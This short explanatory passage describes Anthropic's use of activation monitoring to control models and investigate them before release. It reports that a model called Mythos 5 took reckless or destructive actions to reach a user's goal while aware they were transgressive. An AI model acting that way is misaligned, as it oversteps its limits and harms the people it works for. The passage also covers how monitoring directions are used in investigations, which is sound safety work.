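Anthropic uses activation monitoring both to control models and to investigate them before release. Its analyses of Mythos 5 indicated that when the model took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, it was aware that they were transgressive. A direction that is too unreliable to block requests automatically can still be useful in such investigations, because researchers can check what it flags against other evidence.
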